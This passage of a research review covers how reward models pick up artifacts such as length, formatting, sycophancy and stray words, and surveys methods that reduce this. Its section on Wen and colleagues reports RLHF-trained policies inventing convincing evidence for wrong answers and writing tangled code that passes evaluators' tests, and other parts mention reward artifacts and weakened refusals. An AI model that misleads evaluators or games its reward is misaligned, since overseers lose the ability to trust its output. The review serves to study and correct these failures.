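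The search found several things that the makers of a general-purpose dataset probably did not want. Some comparisons favoured answers that complied with unsafe requests. Others taught the model to go along with speculative ideas about physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from, or add links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive topics. Training on Dolci also increased the use of formatting such as bold text, emoji and tables.

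The result on unsafe requests illustrates an artifact. After training, the model refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement, but it also refused fewer harmful ones. One explanation is that the data rewarded refusing less in general, rather than refusing only harmful requests.

A pattern in the preference data is not always the main cause of the behaviour. The model scored high on tests of general sycophancy before it trained on the comparisons, and this training changed the scores only slightly. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the questionable fan fiction from the comparisons, training still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They found far more similar examples in the data from the previous training stage, in which the model had learned by imitating sample answers.

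The experiments used direct preference optimisation instead of a reward model, so they show what a policy learns from a dataset. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons might learn somewhat different patterns. The test of the predictions also used prompts from Dolci, so it doesn't show how well the predictions would hold for unfamiliar prompts. The search can only find concepts that the autoencoder represents.

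### Reward models inside commercial systems

The reward models in all these tests are public. The companies behind the leading chatbots rarely publish their reward models or the comparisons used to train them, so outsiders can't run the same tests. Fein and colleagues think it plausible that reward models are also sensitive to the writing styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but they can't check without access to the probabilities those companies' models assign to text.

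Bharadwaj and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two answers was better. The models chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This matters for developers who use language models to label their comparisons. However, the test used chatbots as judges, not the reward models that trained them, and these three chatbots date from 2024 and 2025.

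*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026), a rare disclosure from inside a company, reports that after the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company later traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as any other answer.

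OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without these words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The signal was intended to reward playfulness, and the word "goblin" was an artifact that some playful answers happened to contain.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, but as creature words became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data that GPT-5.5 learned to imitate. It describes a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training examples and strengthen the habit. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company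 added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

The account shows that an artifact in a reward signal can reach a commercial product and spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. It omits how OpenAI built the signal, including whether it was fitted to human comparisons, and how much higher answers that mentioned creatures scored. Goblins were easy to notice and count, but a reward for sounding certain would be harder to detect because no single word indicates it.

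## When the feedback itself departs from what people want

A reward model can learn correctly from feedback and still be wrong, because the feedback doesn't reflect what people want. Suppose raters in a hurry choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time. A model that scores the wrong answer higher correctly predicts their usual choice, although none of them wanted to be misinformed. This differs from a model that scores answers by length when raters chose them for accuracy, because in that case the feedback was sound and the model learned the wrong lesson from it.

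If the model has learned to reward length instead of accuracy, adding comparisons in which the more accurate answer is shorter will correct it, but adding more of the old kind won't. More comparisons from the hurried raters reinforce the error. The right answer has a 15% chance of winning a majority of 25 comparisons by luck, a 2% chance with 101, and practically none with 1,001. As comparisons are added, the model becomes more confident in the wrong ranking, and it scores well when tested on other choices by the same raters.

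Mistaken feedback can still be useful if designers know how people go wrong. For example, a designer who knew how much confidence sways raters could subtract its effect. This correction requires a model of how people turn what they want into feedback, and no such model is perfect.

### How accurate the model of people has to be

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how far an inferred reward can be from the true one if the assumed model of the person is slightly wrong. The paper measures the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between people's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts.

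Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behavior can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person picks points on a line from 0 to 1 and prefers points near 0, but is ten times as likely as the model predicts to pick a point in one interval of width 0.001 near 1. They pick from that interval only about 1% of the time, so the model describes them well. But if the data consist of a single pick from that interval, a learner that relies on the model will infer that the person prefers points near 1.

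The proof puts the quirk exactly where the data happen to lie. Ten independent picks would all land in the interval about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, so the theorem is poor evidence about real datasets. It does show that a small error in the model does not guarantee anything by itself.

The second theorem adds a condition, strong log-concavity, under which a small error in the model does guarantee a small error in the reward. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model. Then, on average over datasets,

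$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)$$

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person visits, and $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. With plenty of data, the reasoning is simple. No model can predict people's actions better than the true probabilities do, so a wrong reward can fit better than the true one by at most the divergence. If the fit falls off steeply around its peak, such a small advantage leaves room for only a small error.

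The condition fails when an action is attractive at low and high values of a parameter but not in between. In one of Hong and colleagues' grids, going up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, so seeing someone go up doesn't show which of the two ranges the parameter is in.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be too loose to be informative. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for a person who discounts the future differently from the model. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, five actions and rewards of up to 4, their formula gives a divergence bound of 133. The squared reward error in their gridworlds can't exceed 9, so the guarantee is informative there only if $c$ is above about 30.

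The experiments are more encouraging than the bound, because small errors in the model of human behavior led to small errors in the inferred reward in both the gridworlds and the game Lunar Lander. In the gridworlds, simulated people chose between a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 3, with lava on the way and a 30% chance of slipping at each step. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad.

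Ten people then played Lunar Lander. They misjudged gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways, which misleads a learner that assumes nearly perfect play. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers shifted the assumed model from perfect play towards an imitation of these players.

This supports work on better models of people, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved its model by mixing in the behaviour it had to explain. Someone modelling chatbot raters doesn't have the right answer to mix in, and may correct one bias while missing another.

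Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. If a reward has a single feature, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 differ by only 0.02, yet policies trained on them will do opposite things. Skalse and Abate's measure removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, rescales both rewards to length 1, and halves the distance between them. The two weights become 1 and −1, which are as far apart as the measure allows.

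Skalse and Abate also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, though several usually fit equally well, and leave open how often log-concavity holds. By Skalse and Abate's measure, very small errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward, as with the discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94. The two papers are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask what a designer can guarantee for every possible reward, while Hong and colleagues' experiments cover a few plausible biases in simple tasks. Those tasks are much simpler than learning a neural reward model for text, which has thousands of features.

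### Options the person never had

A model of the person also includes an assumption about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

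The main example is a grid with lava and a goal. The person considers only paths that end at the goal, because that is what the word "goal" suggests. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so it assumes the person also considered a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal.

A simplified version shows how this misleads the robot. Let the goal be worth 2 and each square of lava cost 1. The person considers two paths to the goal, one across three squares of lava and one across four, and picks the first. The robot doesn't know the cost of lava and compares the true value with 0.2. With a reliability of 1, the choice formula gives the person's choice these probabilities:

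| Options the robot assumes | If lava costs 1 | If lava costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The two paths to the goal | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Those two, and a path with no lava and no goal | 0.24 | 0.48 |

If the robot knows the person's real options, the person's choice favours the true cost by 4 to 3. If it wrongly assumes the extra option was available, the same choice favours the wrong cost by 2 to 1, because the robot believes the person turned down a path without lava. In Freedman and colleagues' own grid, this mistake lowered the robot's return by 0.666 compared with a robot that knew the real options.

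They also generated random sets of options in four other grids, with 24 cases for each kind of mistake. The table gives the average loss, again compared with a robot that knew the options:

| Could the person choose the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
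| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The robot's mistakes about which options the person had did little harm on average when the person could choose the best option. The effects of assuming too few options and assuming too many cancelled out exactly, because swapping the person's actual set of options with the set the robot assumed turns one mistake into the other. They cancel only if the person would make the same choice from either set and both mistakes are equally likely.

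The largest losses came when the best option was unavailable to the person and the robot also left out some of the options the person did have. Suppose the person can take only two long paths through a lot of lava and picks the slightly better one. If the robot leaves out the worse path and assumes that shorter, safer ones were available, the person's choice looks like the worst of the set. The robot then infers that the person likes long paths and lava, when they actually dislike both. Such cases were rare. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, and a single case with a loss of 24.7 accounts for half of the 2.06.

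Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming that people have many options. This makes the complete reversal less likely, but it doesn't prevent the mistake in the goal example, where the robot assumed the person had an option they didn't have.

### When approval and correctness part

A rater who compares two answers on a screen can see both but may still be unable to judge them on their merits. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a policy is trained on the approval of such raters.

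In one task, a language model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs. Both tasks had known right answers. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the answer to each reading question, and a program counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, which contained 34 on average.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward model fitted to general chat preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task, so they based the reward on how their evaluators checked programs, which was usually with two or three simple tests. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests.

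Then 35 people judged answers to the reading questions, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. They did this for answers from before and after training:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
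| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the answers given after training, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. The trained policy invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, correctness rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

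In programming, the two simple tests predicted an evaluator's verdict (correlation of 0.59) almost as well as another evaluator did (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49). The tests were therefore a good reward by the usual standard of how well a reward predicts human judgement, even though the evaluators' judgement departed from correctness.

The reading results are less convincing. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. The code also shortened the passages given to the policy so much that about 86–88% no longer contained the answer, according to GPT-4o. Since the policy usually couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't check it against the passage, the policy could learn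 little except persuasion.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and different prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The short passages therefore explain why the policy didn't get better at the task, but they don't by themselves explain why it got worse in the original setting.

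They didn't repeat the study with people or retrain on the other two rewards. In programming, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

The study still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a policy that has learned to be persuasive, even when they can read the passage, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a policy. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

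### Telling an artifact from a preference

Wen and colleagues could call their evaluators mistaken because the questions had right answers. There is no right answer to how long a chatbot's reply should be. If raters often choose longer replies, length may be an artifact or something they want, and three tests can help to tell which:

- **Editing.** Pad a reply without adding content. Does the padding sway the rater?
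- **Reflection.** Explain what the padding adds and give the rater time. Do they still want it?
- **Agreement.** Do other people want it too?

The results depend on why the rater chose the longer reply:

| Why the rater chose the longer reply | Padding sways them | They want it on reflection | Others agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contained more facts | No | No | No |
| It looked more thorough at a glance | Yes | No | Often |
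| They need enough text for a five-minute talk | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

Only the rater preparing a talk wanted length itself. If a reward model learns to favor length from the rater who wanted facts, it has inferred the wrong preference from the feedback, and more varied comparisons would correct it. If it learns this from the rater who only glanced at the answers, it has learned the feedback accurately, but the feedback doesn't reflect what the rater wants. Only giving raters better conditions for judging would help in that case.

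Editing a response is the most direct way to find out whether one of its features influences a judgement. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting experiment, reward models favoured the longer version far more often than people did, which suggests that the models had generalised wrongly from their training data. But added words also add content, so an edit rarely changes length alone. The test also doesn't show whether the rater would approve of the influence.

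Reflection addresses that, and the people who settled the reading questions without a time limit came close to it. But reflection is slow, which is why developers rely on quick judgements. The experimenter's wording also matters, since few people will defend text they have just been told is padding. Some people may also endorse the preference they think they should have, such as a reader who asks for brevity but keeps going back to the longer replies.

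Agreement is the least useful of these tests for finding artifacts because people share weaknesses. In Wen and colleagues' study, training raised the error rates of 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward. People can also disagree without anyone being wrong, like Peng and colleagues' chef and mushroom collector. But agreement can show whether a preference belongs in a reward model that serves everyone.

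### Whether there is an intent to find

All of this assumes that the person wants something definite. Someone who has never thought about the length of a reply may have no preference until a researcher asks, and their answer may then depend on how the question is worded or on the reply they read just before. If so, there was no intended reward beforehand for a learned reward to depart from. People gave Merker and colleagues' robot conflicting demonstrations of how far to keep from a person. They may have had different preferences all along, or they may have formed them on the spot.

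People's preferences may be unsettled on some points, but rarely on all of them. Someone with no preference between a 200-word answer and a 400-word one usually still objects to being told something false. Many ways of scoring answers may fit what that person wants, but one that favours a convincing wrong answer does not. If all the scorings that fit agree on the best behaviour, the person doesn't need to have settled on one.

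Another response is to treat a person's intent as what they would say given enough time, the relevant facts and neutral wording, even if they only form the preference while answering. Developers can measure this, but they have to choose the conditions. If two fair ways of asking produce opposite answers, the feedback doesn't determine which answer to use, so whoever picks one is deciding on the person's behalf.

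A developer could also let users ask for the length they want, but a chatbot's replies must still have some default length. People who read long replies every day may come to expect them, and their later feedback would then appear to confirm a preference that the chatbot had created. The objection is therefore serious for style, but much weaker for factual accuracy.

### Pooling people who disagree

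Feedback from people with settled views can still mislead when a developer pools their answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and the other 20% gain 20. The average utility of the information is 3.2, but users reject it in 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit scores it about 1.4 below other content.

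If the low-income students gained 2 instead of 20, the average would fall to −0.4, but every comparison would come out the same, because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer an option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

They also prove that if all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit recovers the ranking by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, which averages 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most raters prefer A. Without C in the comparisons, A would have come first.

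The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the raters who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

Pooling doesn't cause this harm when the hidden influences are random and affect every option alike, because the ranking then usually matches the average. Problems arise when people disagree mainly about particular answers, as with the grant.

To detect this, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested these models on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the researchers used each half separately, but only 53% when they combined the halves. The researchers could detect the conflict from this drop, even though the comparisons weren't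 labeled by half.

The researchers then scored each answer at the low end of its range, to penalise answers on which the feedback conflicts. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one for 25% of these prompts, while the better of two cautious versions did so for 13%. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

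The same caution would be a mistake for the grant. The low end of the range there is the loss of 1 to high-income students, so the chatbot would still leave out information worth 3.2 on average. A wide range shows that the feedback conflicts, but not whether people want different things or some are mistaken.

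## Training methods that make reward models rely less on artifacts

When an artifact and the rater's real reason fit the comparisons equally well, a training method can favour the real reason only if it has information that the comparisons lack. This information might be an assumption about what matters in general, a list of suspected artifacts, rewritten answers, unlabelled examples from a new setting, or the reasons people give for their choices. In each case, designers have to know something beforehand, and the method can do harm if they are wrong.

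### Adding answers to other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make the most general assumption, which is that what people want from an answer depends on the prompt. Length, bold text and stock phrases can be the same for any prompt, so they should not affect the score. Nobody has to list these artifacts beforehand.

The argument for the method uses a simple causal model of how labels arise. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ is

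$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_S\, S(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta_A\, A(y_1, y_2)\big)$$

Here $S$ measures how much better $y_1$ meets the prompt, and $A$ measures the difference in artifacts. If $S$ and $A$ always rise and fall together, no amount of data can show whether $\beta_A$ is zero. But pairing the same two answers with a different prompt changes $S$ but not $A$. If neither answer meets the new prompt, the label should be a tie, and a model that still scores the longer one higher is relying on $A$.

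RRM makes such cases by shuffling the dataset twice, which gives each prompt four extra answers that belong to two other prompts. Two rules supply the labels:

- An answer to this prompt beats an answer to another prompt.
- Two answers to other prompts tie.

Each original comparison yields eight new pairs under the first rule and six under the second. Suppose 10% of preferred answers start with a stock phrase and no rejected answer does. In 1,000 original comparisons, the phrase appears only in the winner 100 times. In the 8,000 new pairs that have a winner, it appears only in the winner about 380 times and only in the loser about as often. Across both sets, when only one answer has the phrase, that answer wins 56% of the time, down from 100% in the original comparisons.

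The new pairs weaken the correlation between the artifact and the label but don't remove it. Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on the enlarged dataset leaves no causal link from artifact to label, but the phrase still predicts which answer wins in the original pairs. A flexible enough model could learn to reward the phrase only when both answers fit the prompt.

Their experiments suggest that the dilution helps. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers and trained an ordinary reward model and RRM on this data. They then generated 8 or 64 answers per prompt, added the phrase to a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them, and used each reward model to pick the best one. A model unaffected by the phrase would pick answers containing it about as often as they occur. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, though the paper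 plots the rates without stating them. The same happened with an emoji at the end of the answer.

On RewardBench, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and code, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a loss. For a smaller model that also got worse at reasoning, they offer a better explanation: part of what makes reasoning good does not depend on the prompt. A miscalculated sum is wrong under any prompt, but the second rule trains the model to score it the same as a correct sum when neither answers the question.

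The same problem affects safety. If a safe answer and a dangerous one were both written for other prompts, RRM labels them a tie. It can even label a dangerous answer the winner if only that answer fits the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using a safety model or written principles to filter the new pairs in future versions.

The assumption also fails in the other direction. Whether an answer flatters the user depends on what the user said, so sycophancy is part of $S$ and the new pairs don't correct for it.

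### Penalising artifacts by name

If developers suspect an artifact, they can penalise it directly. ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for length. Its reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, that sum to the total score. Training pushes the length score to correlate with the answer's length and the quality score to be uncorrelated with length. Developers then train the policy on the quality score alone.

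Liu and colleagues trained policies on an ordinary reward model, on ODIN and on RRM, using direct preference optimisation, and compared the policies' answers with GPT-4's on an automatic benchmark:

| Reward model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

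ODIN's policy gave the shortest answers and did much better than the ordinary policy after the adjustment, but it won fewer of the unadjusted comparisons. We can't tell from the win rates alone whether the benchmark's judge simply prefers long answers, in which case nothing of value was lost, or whether some of the missing 857 characters were useful and the adjustment hides their loss.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, extend the approach to several artifacts at once. They think of lengthening an answer or changing its tone as a transformation that should leave the reward unchanged, a property called invariance. Averaging over every possible transformation is intractable, so their method, PRISM, works with measured features instead. Let $\Phi_j(y)$ be the amount of artifact $j$ in an answer. The method first computes how similar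 the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ are in their artifacts,

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\Phi_j(y_w) - \Phi_j(y_l)\big)^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1 and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls off. $K$ is 1 if the two answers have the same artifacts and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

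The term $\lambda_1 K$ requires a larger lead when the answers have similar artifacts, so the pairs that artifacts can't explain correct the model more strongly. The effect is small because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. At a lead of 1, the correction from such a pair is about 7% stronger. The last term acts more directly, by penalising any correlation between the reward and an artifact within a batch of answers.

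PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary model of the same size and 87.0 for the next-best model in the comparison. On RM-Bench, PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary model's correlated strongly with length. But style still misled PRISM on the hardest part of that benchmark, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It was right only 46.9% of the time there, which is worse than guessing.

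Zero correlation isn't always the right target either. Suppose accurate answers tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5, and people care only about accuracy. The intended reward then has a correlation of 0.5 with length. With both features measured in standard deviations, the model can bring this down to zero by learning

$$r = \text{accuracy} - 0.5 \cdot \text{length}$$

This reward scores the shorter of two equally accurate answers higher, so a strong enough length penalty replaces a bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones. ODIN's penalty has the same flaw. Fein and colleagues found a bias toward short answers in several newer reward models, although they attributed it to the choice of training data.

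The designers' choice of artifacts also matters a lot. PRISM computes length and variety of vocabulary by simple rules, and uses GPT-4o to rate each answer from 0 to 10 for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Including helpfulness is odd because, if it is treated like the others, the penalty discourages the model from rewarding the quality that most raters are asked to judge.

### Ties between equally good answers

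A more precise way to train a reward model to ignore length is to give it pairs of answers that differ only in length and label them as ties. These labels don't apply to pairs in which the longer answer is also more accurate, so they don't train the model to penalize length.

Let $m$ be the difference between the two answers' rewards. Counting each answer as the winner half the time gives the loss

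$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a tie is smallest at $m = 0$. In the example of accuracy and length, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fitted the training pairs equally well. On a tie with a length difference of 1, these weights give losses of 0.69, 0.81 and 1.13. Training on the tie therefore favours the weights that ignore length, without worsening the fit to the original comparisons.

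In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) examine which ties are worth training on when there are too many to use. They study direct preference optimisation, in which an answer's implicit reward depends on how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the base model is. They make each tie by pairing the preferred answer from a comparison with a version altered by a known transformation, which changes the artifact but leaves the substance roughly intact.

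If $d$ is the difference in artifacts within a tie and $\beta$ scales the implicit reward, the tie pushes on the artifact weights with a force of

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

A tie has no effect if the policy already scores the two responses equally. The direction in which a tie changes the weights also matters, because training adjusts the other weights in response, and some ties can even increase the policy's reliance on artifacts. Ranking ties exactly by their effect therefore requires knowing the artifact features and the curvature of the loss, which are often unknown or hard to estimate.

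Moya and colleagues also derive a cheap substitute that needs only the margin $m$. If the artifact differences follow a bell curve of the same shape as in the original data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

$$m \tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

A tie with a margin of 2 should help about 300 times as much as one with a margin of 0.1, so the best choice is the ties with the largest margins. Both results hold for small changes to a policy that is linear in its features. In tests that also covered neural networks and large language models, the selection rules reduced reliance on artifacts about as much as random selection did, while using fewer ties.

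Selecting ties by margin can favor faulty ones when the transformation is imperfect. Suppose padding an answer introduces a factual error in 1% of cases. The policy may rightly score those versions much lower, so they have large margins and are among the first ties selected. Training on them teaches the policy to ignore the errors. Someone would have to check the selected ties, though this is easier than checking the whole pool.

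### Unlabelled examples from the new setting

Sometimes designers can't name the artifact but know where they will use the reward model. For example, they may have labelled comparisons in English (the source) and unlabelled answers in Korean (the target). *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses the unlabelled answers to discourage the reward model from relying on patterns that exist only in the labelled data.

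Their method, DIAL, adds a second network, the critic, to the reward model. The critic tries to tell source answers from target answers by their internal activations. The language model underneath learns to make this impossible, while the reward output learns from the labelled comparisons as usual. The critic measures the Wasserstein distance $W$, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. Wu and Choudhury justify the method with the bound

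$$\text{error on target} \le \text{error on source} + \frac{K}{2}\, W$$

where $K$ limits how fast the reward can change between similar answers. But the bound holds only if similar answers in the two settings are also of similar quality, and unlabelled data can't show whether they are. If the better answers in one setting resemble the worse answers in the other, $W$ can be tiny and the reward model wrong about nearly every pair.

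To test DIAL on an artifact, Wu and Choudhury gave models lists of five foods and asked which was the odd one out. During training, four of the foods always came from the same category, such as fruit. The intended rule is to pick the item that differs from the rest, but picking the item that isn't fruit also works on every training list. The test used lists in which most items came from another category, such as snacks.

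Over all 20 combinations of source and target category, the ordinary model averaged 31.8% and DIAL averaged 55.9%, while guessing would give 20%. DIAL beat the ordinary model in every combination. Wu and Choudhury conclude that the ordinary model learned to avoid the source category, which is plausible for the combinations where it scored worst. With fruit as the source and snacks as the target, a model that only avoided fruit would guess on most lists and always be wrong when the odd item was a fruit, so it would score about 15%. The ordinary model scored 9.1%. Its average of 31.8% is too high for that rule alone, so in other combinations it had probably learned something closer to the intended rule.

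DIAL still got 44% of the answers wrong, and its designers explain how it can fail. If the training lists are mostly fruit with one vegetable, and the target lists are mostly vegetables with one fruit, the model can give fruits and vegetables matching activations and keep the rule "not fruit". They suggest more varied target data as a remedy.

The gains on ordinary data were smaller. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the model was trained on English comparisons and tested on Korean, Thai and Chinese. It rose from 84.5% to 92.0% when the model had only ten labelled comparisons about safety and 130,000 unlabelled examples.

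Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during reinforcement learning, treating the policy's latest answers as the target. The policy learned faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts in a task of deciding whether to answer a question or refuse. This approach needs no new labels to address the distribution shift that training the policy causes. But it carries a risk when the policy gets worse. Half of the answers in the labelled comparisons are preferred, so if 90% of the policy's new answers are bad, making the two sets indistinguishable pushes some bad answers towards the activations of good ones.

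### Using a stated reason

The methods so far rely on what designers know. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) relies instead on the rater, who adds a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". These reasons identify what mattered in the choice, as Peng and colleagues' feature questions and swaps do, but they don't require a list of features whose values a computer can swap.

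Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a robot's movement, the task and the reason as lists of numbers of equal length. A frozen language model turns the task description into $\theta$ and the reason into $\psi$, and a trainable network turns the movement into $\phi$. The reward is $\phi \cdot \theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into the part that points along the reason and the rest, which splits the reward in two:

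$$r_{\text{reason}} = \frac{(\phi \cdot \psi)(\psi \cdot \theta)}{\|\psi\|^2}, \qquad r_{\text{rest}} = \phi \cdot \theta - r_{\text{reason}}$$

If the rater prefers movement A to movement B, the main part of the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{reason}}(A) - r_{\text{reason}}(B)\big) + \lambda \big(r_{\text{rest}}(A) - r_{\text{rest}}(B)\big)^2$$

The first term makes the stated reason account for the choice, and the second makes the rest of the reward equal for the two responses. A looser version only requires the reason to account for more of the difference than the rest does. Both versions limit the share of the total reward that comes from the reason, so that the rest doesn't vanish.

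In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task the larger cube always had the same colour, and the colours swapped for the test. In another test, the colour of the background distinguished good movements from bad ones. The table gives the share of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly after the swap, when trained on two tasks:

| Test | Ordinary comparisons | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, loose |
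|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the larger cube, from measurements | 60.0% | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Place the larger cube, from measurements | 82.0% | 94.0% | 80.7% |
| Pick up the larger cube, from images | 16.7% | 70.7% | 43.3% |
| Push the larger cube, from images | 67.3% | 98.7% | 92.7% |
| Push a puck, background swapped | 36.7% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Push a puck past a wall, background swapped | 22.7% | 76.0% | 90.0% |

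The strict version did best when size was the raters' only reason, and the loose version did best when they could have several reasons. The strict version's lead shrank when measurements came from four tasks instead of two, and on one of the four it did worse than ordinary comparisons (86.0% against 90.7%). Collecting reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons worked nearly as well as collecting them for all (78.3% against 82.0% in the first test).

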